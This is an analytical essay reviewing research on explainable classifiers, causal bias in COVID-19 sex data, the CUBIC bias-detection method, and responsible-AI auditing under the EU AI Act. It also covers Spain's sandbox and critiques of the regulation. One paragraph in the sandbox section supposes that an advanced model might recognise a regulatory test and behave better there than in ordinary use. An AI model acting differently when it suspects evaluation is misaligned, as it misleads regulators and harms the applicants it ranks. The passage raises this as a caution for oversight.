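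The models' average accuracy fell at every step, from 93.8% to 90.1%. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues take this as evidence that explaining is harder than predicting alone. The table supports a narrower conclusion, because no single model declined at every step and most of the overall fall comes from Qwen3 VL 8B. Without it, the average falls from 93.3% to 92.5%. Llama 4 Scout did slightly better with axioms than with no explanation. All four models are also much weaker than the best ones of late 2026.

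The results on the quality of the explanations are more convincing. Another language model scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on nine criteria. Axioms scored 2.31 for mentioning the important things in the image and 2.97 for logical coherence, while the other formats scored at least 3.62 and 4.72 respectively. But axioms scored 4.94 for conciseness and 4.40 for avoiding false claims. The models had learned the form of a logical definition but put little content into it. Three researchers scored 192 of the runs by hand, and their scores had a correlation above 0.60 with the automatic ones on six of the nine criteria.

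Accuracy correlated most consistently with whether an explanation named features that distinguish the chosen class from the alternatives. The correlation was 0.30 to 0.35 for the three less formal kinds of explanation and 0.21 for axioms. A vague explanation could therefore serve as a warning that the label is wrong, although with correlations of this size many errors would go undetected.

None of these scores measures faithfulness. The judging model was given the image and the explanation, so it could check that a flower has five petals, but not that the classifier had counted them. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (2025) proposes a more direct test that removes one kind of input and checks whether the prediction changes. If a model gives the same answer without the image, an explanation that cites the image must be wrong. The problem is smaller in EXPLANet because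 its second network receives only the detected elements.

Explanation does not always have to reduce accuracy. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) describes a system in which one language model writes explanations, a second makes predictions from them, and a third adjusts the prompts to align the two. The system improved both the explanations and the predictions, though on a different kind of task. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues asked for explanations from models that had not been trained to give them, and they suggest that training models to explain formally might prevent the loss of accuracy.

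### Sex, gender and COVID-19

The gender classifier relied on a pattern that held in its photographs but has little to do with what makes someone a woman. Medical data can contain similar patterns. Early in the pandemic, studies reported that COVID-19 killed more men than women, for instance 2.8% of infected men and 1.7% of infected women in China. *Gender and sex bias in COVID-19 epidemiological data*, which Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues published in 2023, examines whether being male causes the higher risk or something else explains it.

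The answer matters for prediction, as an invented example shows. Suppose COVID-19 kills 4% of infected smokers and 1% of infected non-smokers, whatever their sex, and that half of men smoke but only a fifth of women. Then 2.5% of infected men and 1.6% of infected women die. A model that uses only a patient's sex will rate a non-smoking man as higher risk than a woman who smokes, although her risk is four times his. If a hospital used that model to decide who gets an intensive care bed, it would discriminate against her on the basis of a correct statistic. Biased allocation of intensive care is the paper's own example of the harm non-causal models can do.

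In the 2021 preprint *Questioning causality on sex, gender and COVID-19, and identifying bias*, which preceded the article, Díaz-Rodríguez, Binkytė-Sadauskienė and colleagues reviewed the literature and analysed figures from 61 countries that report cases by sex. They identified smoking, drinking, gender roles and psychological stress as factors that might account for the difference between the sexes. Some of these would be confounders, which influence both of the correlated variables. Others would be mediators, which lie on the path from one variable to the other, as when social norms lead more men to smoke and smoking damages their lungs. The distinction affects what a health service should do, because it can help people stop smoking but can't change a social norm quickly.

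An apparent cause can also be an effect. One study in their review found that men in respiratory intensive care were more likely to deteriorate or die if their testosterone was low, but severe illness may itself lower testosterone. Testing could also introduce error. According to *Why gender and sex matter in infectious disease modelling*, men in many places took fewer tests than women and were more likely to test positive. If men mostly got tested once they were seriously ill, their mild cases would be missing from the records, and the disease would look deadlier for men than it was.

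The preprint lists eight papers that describe men as more vulnerable and overstates its case by saying that none of them shows statistical significance. Its own list marks two as significant. The 2023 article, by contrast, accepts that there is a "clear correlation". Larger data sets support this. *Temporal trends of sex differences for COVID-19 infection, hospitalisation, severe disease*, a meta-analysis of 229 studies with more than 10 million patients, found higher rates among men for every outcome from infection to death. Its authors add that sex may still not be the cause.

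So the warning about causes is better supported than the doubts about the correlation. But the preprint doesn't establish which factors are responsible. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues based their causal diagram on relationships reported in other papers, and acknowledge that confirming it would require formal causal methods. Biological explanations, such as women's stronger immune response, also remain possible.

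### Finding a bias without a list of suspects

In the COVID-19 case, researchers knew which variable to suspect, but an image classifier may rely on something nobody has thought of. The usual way to find out is to study its mistakes, but this fails when the test images share the bias of the training images. If everyone with glasses in both sets is blonde and nobody else is, a classifier meant to detect glasses can look for blonde hair instead and make no mistakes.

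Méndez, Bontempo and colleagues (2025), in *CUBIC*, a paper Díaz-Rodríguez co-wrote, get round this by testing the classifier with words. They use CLIP, a model that turns images and text into lists of 512 numbers, in such a way that a picture and its description get similar lists. A simple classifier on top of CLIP draws a flat boundary through this space, with glasses on one side and no glasses on the other. Because text lives in the same space, they can check which way a word pushes:

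score = n · [f(person, blonde) − f(person)] ÷ ‖f(person, blonde) − f(person)‖

Here f is the vector CLIP produces for a piece of text, and n is a unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. The score is the cosine of the angle between n and the shift in f that the word "blonde" causes. It is positive if the word moves f towards one class, negative if it moves f towards the other, and zero if it does neither.

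CUBIC calculates this for about 160,000 concepts that the researchers extracted from image captions. A language model then removes concepts that belong to the task, such as "sunglasses", and the remaining concepts with the highest scores are the suspected biases.

Méndez and colleagues tested the method on biases they created themselves. They removed images from two collections until, for example, nearly all the water birds appeared against water, and trained more than 4,000 classifiers on the remaining images. The table shows how often each method ranked the strongest bias first, or among its top five. DrML needs a list of candidate concepts, and B2T works from the classifier's mistakes.

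| Test | Method | Ranked first | In top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, with a list of candidates | DrML | 27.2% | 67.0% |
| Faces, with a list of candidates | CUBIC | 31.1% | 73.1% |
| Faces, no list | B2T | 4.4% | 14.5% |
| Faces, no list | CUBIC | 21.3% | 37.3% |
| Birds, no list | B2T | 33.3% | 62.5% |
| Birds, no list | CUBIC | 29.2% | 70.8% |

The large improvement is on faces without a list, the situation CUBIC was made for. There were only 12 bird classifiers, so the differences on birds amount to one or two cases. Even on faces, the bias was missing from CUBIC's top five in more than 60% of cases. An auditor could use CUBIC's list to decide what to investigate, but a list with no apparent biases would not show that a classifier is unbiased.

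The score is better at comparing classifiers than at measuring how biased each one is. Across the 12 bird classifiers, its correlation with the actual bias was 0.99, and on faces the correlation exceeded 0.95 for almost 80% of the concepts and tasks. But a bird classifier with almost no bias towards water scored 0.045, while one with a moderate bias scored −0.002, which is closer to zero. Méndez and colleagues say they don't yet have a way to convert the score into the size of a bias.

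CUBIC also works only for two-class problems and simple classifiers built on CLIP, so it can't audit an arbitrary neural network. It will probably miss anything CLIP represents poorly. That includes much of medical imaging, where an earlier study found classifiers diagnosing COVID-19 from text markers on chest X-rays instead of the lungs.

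## How would ethics principles become rules that can be audited?

An auditor who finds a bias with a tool such as CUBIC also needs a rule against it and someone with a duty to fix it. Díaz-Rodríguez, Del Ser and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting the Dots in Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, try to work out how ethical principles could lead to such rules. They approach the subject along four "axes":

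- Principles: They compare ten principles from UNESCO, five from the telecommunications company Telefónica and four from the European expert group. The lists overlap heavily. All of them appeal to human rights and want people to keep responsibility for decisions.
- Philosophy: One of the authors is Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna. This part asks readers to question claims about human-level AI, to look at how people use AI today, and to consider whether it deserves so much attention next to climate change and poverty.
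- Regulation: They describe the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, which sets stricter duties for riskier uses.
- Requirements: For each of the seven European requirements, they explain what it means, why it matters and which techniques could help to meet it.

Díaz-Rodríguez and her co-authors see a gap between the principles and what developers, standards bodies and legislators do. Often nobody has turned a principle into a procedure that an auditor could run and verify. To test for fairness, for example, one company might check whether its software recommends equal shares of men and women for interview, while another might check whether its software is equally accurate for both. Both companies can say they respect fairness, and an auditor can't fault either until a law or standard specifies which measure to use.

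Díaz-Rodríguez and her co-authors propose the "responsible AI system", which requires "ensuring auditability and accountability during its design, development and use", according to its specifications and the regulation of its domain. A system is auditable if someone can check it against the rules of its sector, general AI rules and the application's specifications. Accountability means establishing, once the audit is complete, who is liable for decisions based on the system's output.

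The paper's case study is a blueprint for medical AI from the Coalition for Health AI. Its criteria include usefulness, safety, fairness and security, but it does not explicitly mention environmental well-being or reproducibility. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues take this as a sign that different domains need different degrees of compliance with the seven requirements, but it could equally mean that the coalition left out something important.

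### A recruitment tool before and after it goes on sale

The AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. It bans some uses, such as social scoring by governments, and imposes strict duties on high-risk uses. For limited-risk uses such as chatbots, it mainly requires that people know they are dealing with a machine. It imposes almost no duties on minimal-risk uses such as spam filters.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. Recruitment is one of the eight high-risk areas in the draft, so the company has seven duties. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

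| Duty | What the company might have to show |
|---|---|
| Risk management | It has looked for ways the tool could harm applicants, such as marking down career breaks, and reduced them |
| Data quality | The past hiring decisions used for training don't simply teach the tool to prefer men |
| Record-keeping | Logs allow an investigator to reconstruct a particular ranking |
| Technical documentation | An authority can understand the design and purpose well enough to check them |
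| Information for users | Employers know that nobody has tested the tool on CVs in Portuguese |
| Human oversight | A recruiter can overrule the ranking and has time to do so |
| Accuracy, robustness and security | Hidden text in a CV can't push an applicant to the top |

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues also recommend reporting performance separately for the features that affect it. If four-fifths of applicants belong to one group, and the tool is correct for 95% of them but only 70% of everyone else, its overall accuracy is still 90%.

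In their scheme, the company tests the tool before the sale in a regulatory sandbox, where it can work on the system under a regulator's supervision. It then completes a conformity assessment, declares that the tool complies with the law, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. After the sale, it follows a monitoring plan, collecting logs and performance figures and reporting serious incidents. The national authority can demand corrections or impose penalties. Monitoring after the sale matters because some problems appear only in use. For example, even a careful audit before the sale could miss errors that arise when employers use a tool built for office jobs to hire warehouse workers.

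The employer can become responsible too. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues point out that someone who adapts a product such as ChatGPT, or uses it for a different purpose, may take on a provider's duties. An employer who sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants could take on these duties.

The duty to inform users recalls Díaz-Rodríguez's prediction, in the December 2022 interview listed by DaSCI, that AI products will come with a leaflet, as medicines do. But patients can rely on a medicine's leaflet largely because a regulator has reviewed the evidence behind it. The 2023 paper similarly calls for independent and impartial bodies to assess AI systems periodically throughout their lifetime.

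The law requires less. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider of a recruitment tool carries out the conformity assessment itself. Of the eight high-risk areas, only biometrics can require an outside assessor before the sale. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other areas, but for now the company would check the leaflet it wrote.

### Is the argument consistent?

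Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues write that robustness and sustainability "are not relevant to responsibility", but shortly afterwards they list robustness among the duties of high-risk systems. A responsible system has to follow the regulation of its domain, so a high-risk system that is not robust, such as a recruitment tool that fails whenever an applicant uses an unusual font, would not be responsible.

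The two statements are compatible if responsibility requires robustness only where the law does. The same fragile tool could then be irresponsible in Spain and responsible in a country without an AI law, as long as it met its own specifications. The authors could reply that an audit should cover ethics as well as law, but it would then have to rely on the principles they consider too vague to audit.

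The relation between trustworthy AI and responsible AI is also unclear. In one passage, trustworthy AI is the broader concept and includes responsible AI, so a system could be responsible without being fully trustworthy. In the next subsection, a responsible system meets the requirements for trustworthy AI and also complies with regulation, which makes responsibility harder to achieve than trustworthiness.

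A third difficulty is deciding what the law should regulate. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues defend regulating "usages rather than models" and conclude that the law should regulate products and their use but not scientific progress. Yet they also support rules for general-purpose AI, warning that its consequences may be hard to reverse without regulation. They welcome a proposal from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, to scrutinise companies' data and design choices as well as the finished application.

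They have a good reason for this exception, because a general-purpose model has no single use that could determine its level of risk. But a duty to test the model or disclose its training data applies to the model itself, before anyone has decided to use it for a particular purpose such as ranking job applicants. Their position would be more consistent if they said the law should regulate uses where it can, and models where the possible uses are too many to list.

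In 2025, four of the six authors wrote another paper on responsible AI systems with two new colleagues, but without Díaz-Rodríguez. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) keeps the definition almost unchanged but reorganises the subject around regulation, trustworthy technology with its standards, auditability with accountability, and governance.

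Their most useful addition is the operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system is meant to work. The company would have to write down, for example, that its tool ranks applicants for office jobs in Spain. If an employer then gave it applications for nursing jobs in Poland, a responsible system should warn that it has little data on such cases, or refuse to rank them. It should also detect when the world has changed so much that its training data are no longer reliable. These are requirements for robustness, which the 2023 paper excluded and the 2025 paper in effect restores. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also admit that practical frameworks for trustworthy AI are "far from common practice".

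### The law in December 2026

*Connecting the Dots* appeared while the European institutions were still negotiating the AI Act. In one place it describes sandboxes as "required" before a product enters the market, and in another as "recommended". Under the adopted Act, each member state must set up or join at least one sandbox, but companies take part voluntarily (Marcelin, 2026, *AI regulatory sandboxes*). A company could therefore sell its recruitment tool without testing it under supervision.

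The law eventually took the same approach to general-purpose AI as the paper. The 2021 draft focused on uses of AI, and the Council and Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models. The final Act regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Providers of general-purpose models generally have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

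The largest change since 2023 is a delay. In July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, which amends the Act and moves several deadlines. The main dates are now these:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on unacceptable uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the start of enforcement |
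| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for national sandboxes, previously 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the eight high-risk areas, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

In December 2026, the recruitment company does not yet have any of the seven duties in the first table. If it puts the tool on the market before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version afterwards without meeting them, until it significantly changes the design. A company that updates its tool often will soon lose this exemption, but the rule also gives it a reason to delay improvements.

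The delay is partly due to late technical standards, which supports the paper's main argument. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Even standards bodies have found it hard to turn principles into procedures that an auditor can follow.

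The omnibus also changes how auditors and providers can check for bias. Finding out whether a tool disadvantages an ethnic group usually requires knowing which applicants belong to it, and data protection law restricts the use of that information. The Act already made an exception for providers of high-risk systems that need to detect and correct bias. The European Union has now extended that exception to employers who use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI. They may process sensitive data only where strictly necessary, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

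Monitoring after the sale, however, will be less uniform. The Commission was supposed to impose a common template for monitoring plans, but now only has to publish guidance and a voluntary template by September 2027. This gives companies more freedom to fit the plan to their own organisation, but may make it harder for authorities to compare recruitment tools.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and delay the requirements. If she is right, the company will face the same excessive burden in December 2027. If Díaz-Rodríguez and her coauthors are right, applicants will have gone without needed protection for sixteen extra months.

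### What Spain's sandbox produced

When *Connecting the Dots* appeared, Spain was preparing a pilot sandbox that Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues hoped would teach regulators how to audit. In April 2025, Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation announced in *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* that it had selected twelve high-risk systems, in areas including biometrics and employment. Expert advisers helped the participants, and the data protection agency, the Bank of Spain and other authorities were also involved. Eleven systems had completed the programme by June 2026, when the ministry held a closing ceremony.

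The main public result is a set of 16 guides that Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, released in December 2025. They include introductory, technical and self-assessment guides, according to the law firm ECIJA's summary, *AESIA publishes 16 guidelines for implementing the European AI Regulation* (2025). The Ministry for Digital Transformation calls them non-binding practical recommendations that don't replace the future standards. They are probably useful to a small company that has never written a risk management plan. But guides and completed programmes can't show whether the systems treated people better afterwards. That would require comparing the systems' errors before and after, or comparing the systems with similar ones that didn't take part.

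Marcelin cites an August 2025 count in which Spain was the only one of the 27 member states with a sandbox in operation, and 16 had announced no plans for one. He warns that differences in resources could lead companies to choose the least demanding sandbox. They would have an incentive to do so because companies that finish receive an exit report, which authorities must take "positively into account" under the article of the Act that activeMind.legal reproduces. A lenient sandbox in one country could therefore help a weak recruitment tool throughout the EU.

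Another, newer problem is that advanced AI models sometimes suspect they are being tested, as the UK AI Security Institute has observed. A regulatory sandbox is a kind of test, so a recruitment tool built on such a model might recognise it and rank applicants more carefully there than in ordinary use. This is an inference, since the institute was not studying sandboxes, and a model that suspects a test may not behave differently in it. A simple scoring model could do neither, but for tools built on advanced language models, the possibility is a reason to rely more on records from real use than on good results in a sandbox.

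### Can a regulation make AI trustworthy?

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt object that the AI Act equates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. An expert can judge that the remaining risks of a recruitment tool are acceptable, but this doesn't establish that applicants have good reason to trust the tool or the employer using it, or that they actually trust it. They might trust a bad tool because it has a CE mark, or distrust a good one because an employer once treated them unfairly.

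Near the end of their paper, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues report the criticism that "trust engineering" may backfire, since nobody can produce trust on command, and that the EU needs impartial intermediaries. They reply only that regulation can still bring the different sides together, which does not answer the objection. Their own proposal for independent assessors is a better reply, because an outside body would give applicants a reason to trust a tool that doesn't depend on the seller's word. The objection is stronger against the AI Act than against the paper, because the Act relies on self-assessment for recruitment tools.

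Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, criticized the European guidelines more harshly in 2019. He had belonged to the expert group that wrote them, and he called the result "ethics washing", meaning that industry uses talk about ethics to delay or replace binding law. He complained that the group had few ethicists and many industry representatives, and that it had dropped the "red lines" he helped draft, which would have ruled out uses such as social scoring and autonomous weapons. He also considered the phrase "trustworthy AI" nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy.

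The paper builds on those guidelines, but parts of it could serve as a reply to Metzinger. Díaz-Rodríguez and her co-authors agree that lists of principles are insufficient, and they want binding law. They also apply trustworthiness to both the system and the people and processes around it. Later events also partly address his criticism, since the guidelines did not prevent a law, and the AI Act bans social scoring. However, the Act excludes military AI, so it does nothing about autonomous weapons. Because the high-risk rules were delayed, a recruitment company can also still advertise its commitment to trustworthy AI, more than seven years after the guidelines, without having to meet the Act's high-risk requirements.

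### Is regulation the key to consensus?

The paper's last argument concerns two public statements from 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May, many leading researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues read the open letter as evidence that AI is advancing faster than regulation, and argue that "regulation is a key for consensus" among the diverging views. They don't endorse a pause or take a clear position on how likely extinction is.

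As support, they say that regulation has encouraged consensus about earlier technologies that developed faster than expected, citing social networks, the internet and mobile communications. They offer no evidence for this. Mobile communications are the best example, because governments and companies agreed on radio frequencies and technical standards, and everyone gained from phones that worked together. Social networks are a poor example, because the EU adopted its Digital Services Act in 2022, about sixteen years after Facebook opened to the general public, and people still disagree about what platforms should remove and whether children should use them.

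People can also accept a law without agreeing on the facts behind it. Someone who fears extinction and someone who finds that fear absurd could both support rules for recruitment tools, because both dislike unfair hiring. They would still disagree about whether to train the next model. The letter raised that question in 2023, and rules based on use barely address it, because a dangerous model could cause harm before anyone uses it for a high-risk purpose. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models addresses it more directly, since it covers evaluation and systemic risk, but it regulates models, an approach the paper accepts only as an exception.

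The analogy is weakest on timing. Legislators could wait to see what social networks did and then correct some of the damage. If the signatories of the extinction statement are right about the danger, legislators may not have that chance with AI.
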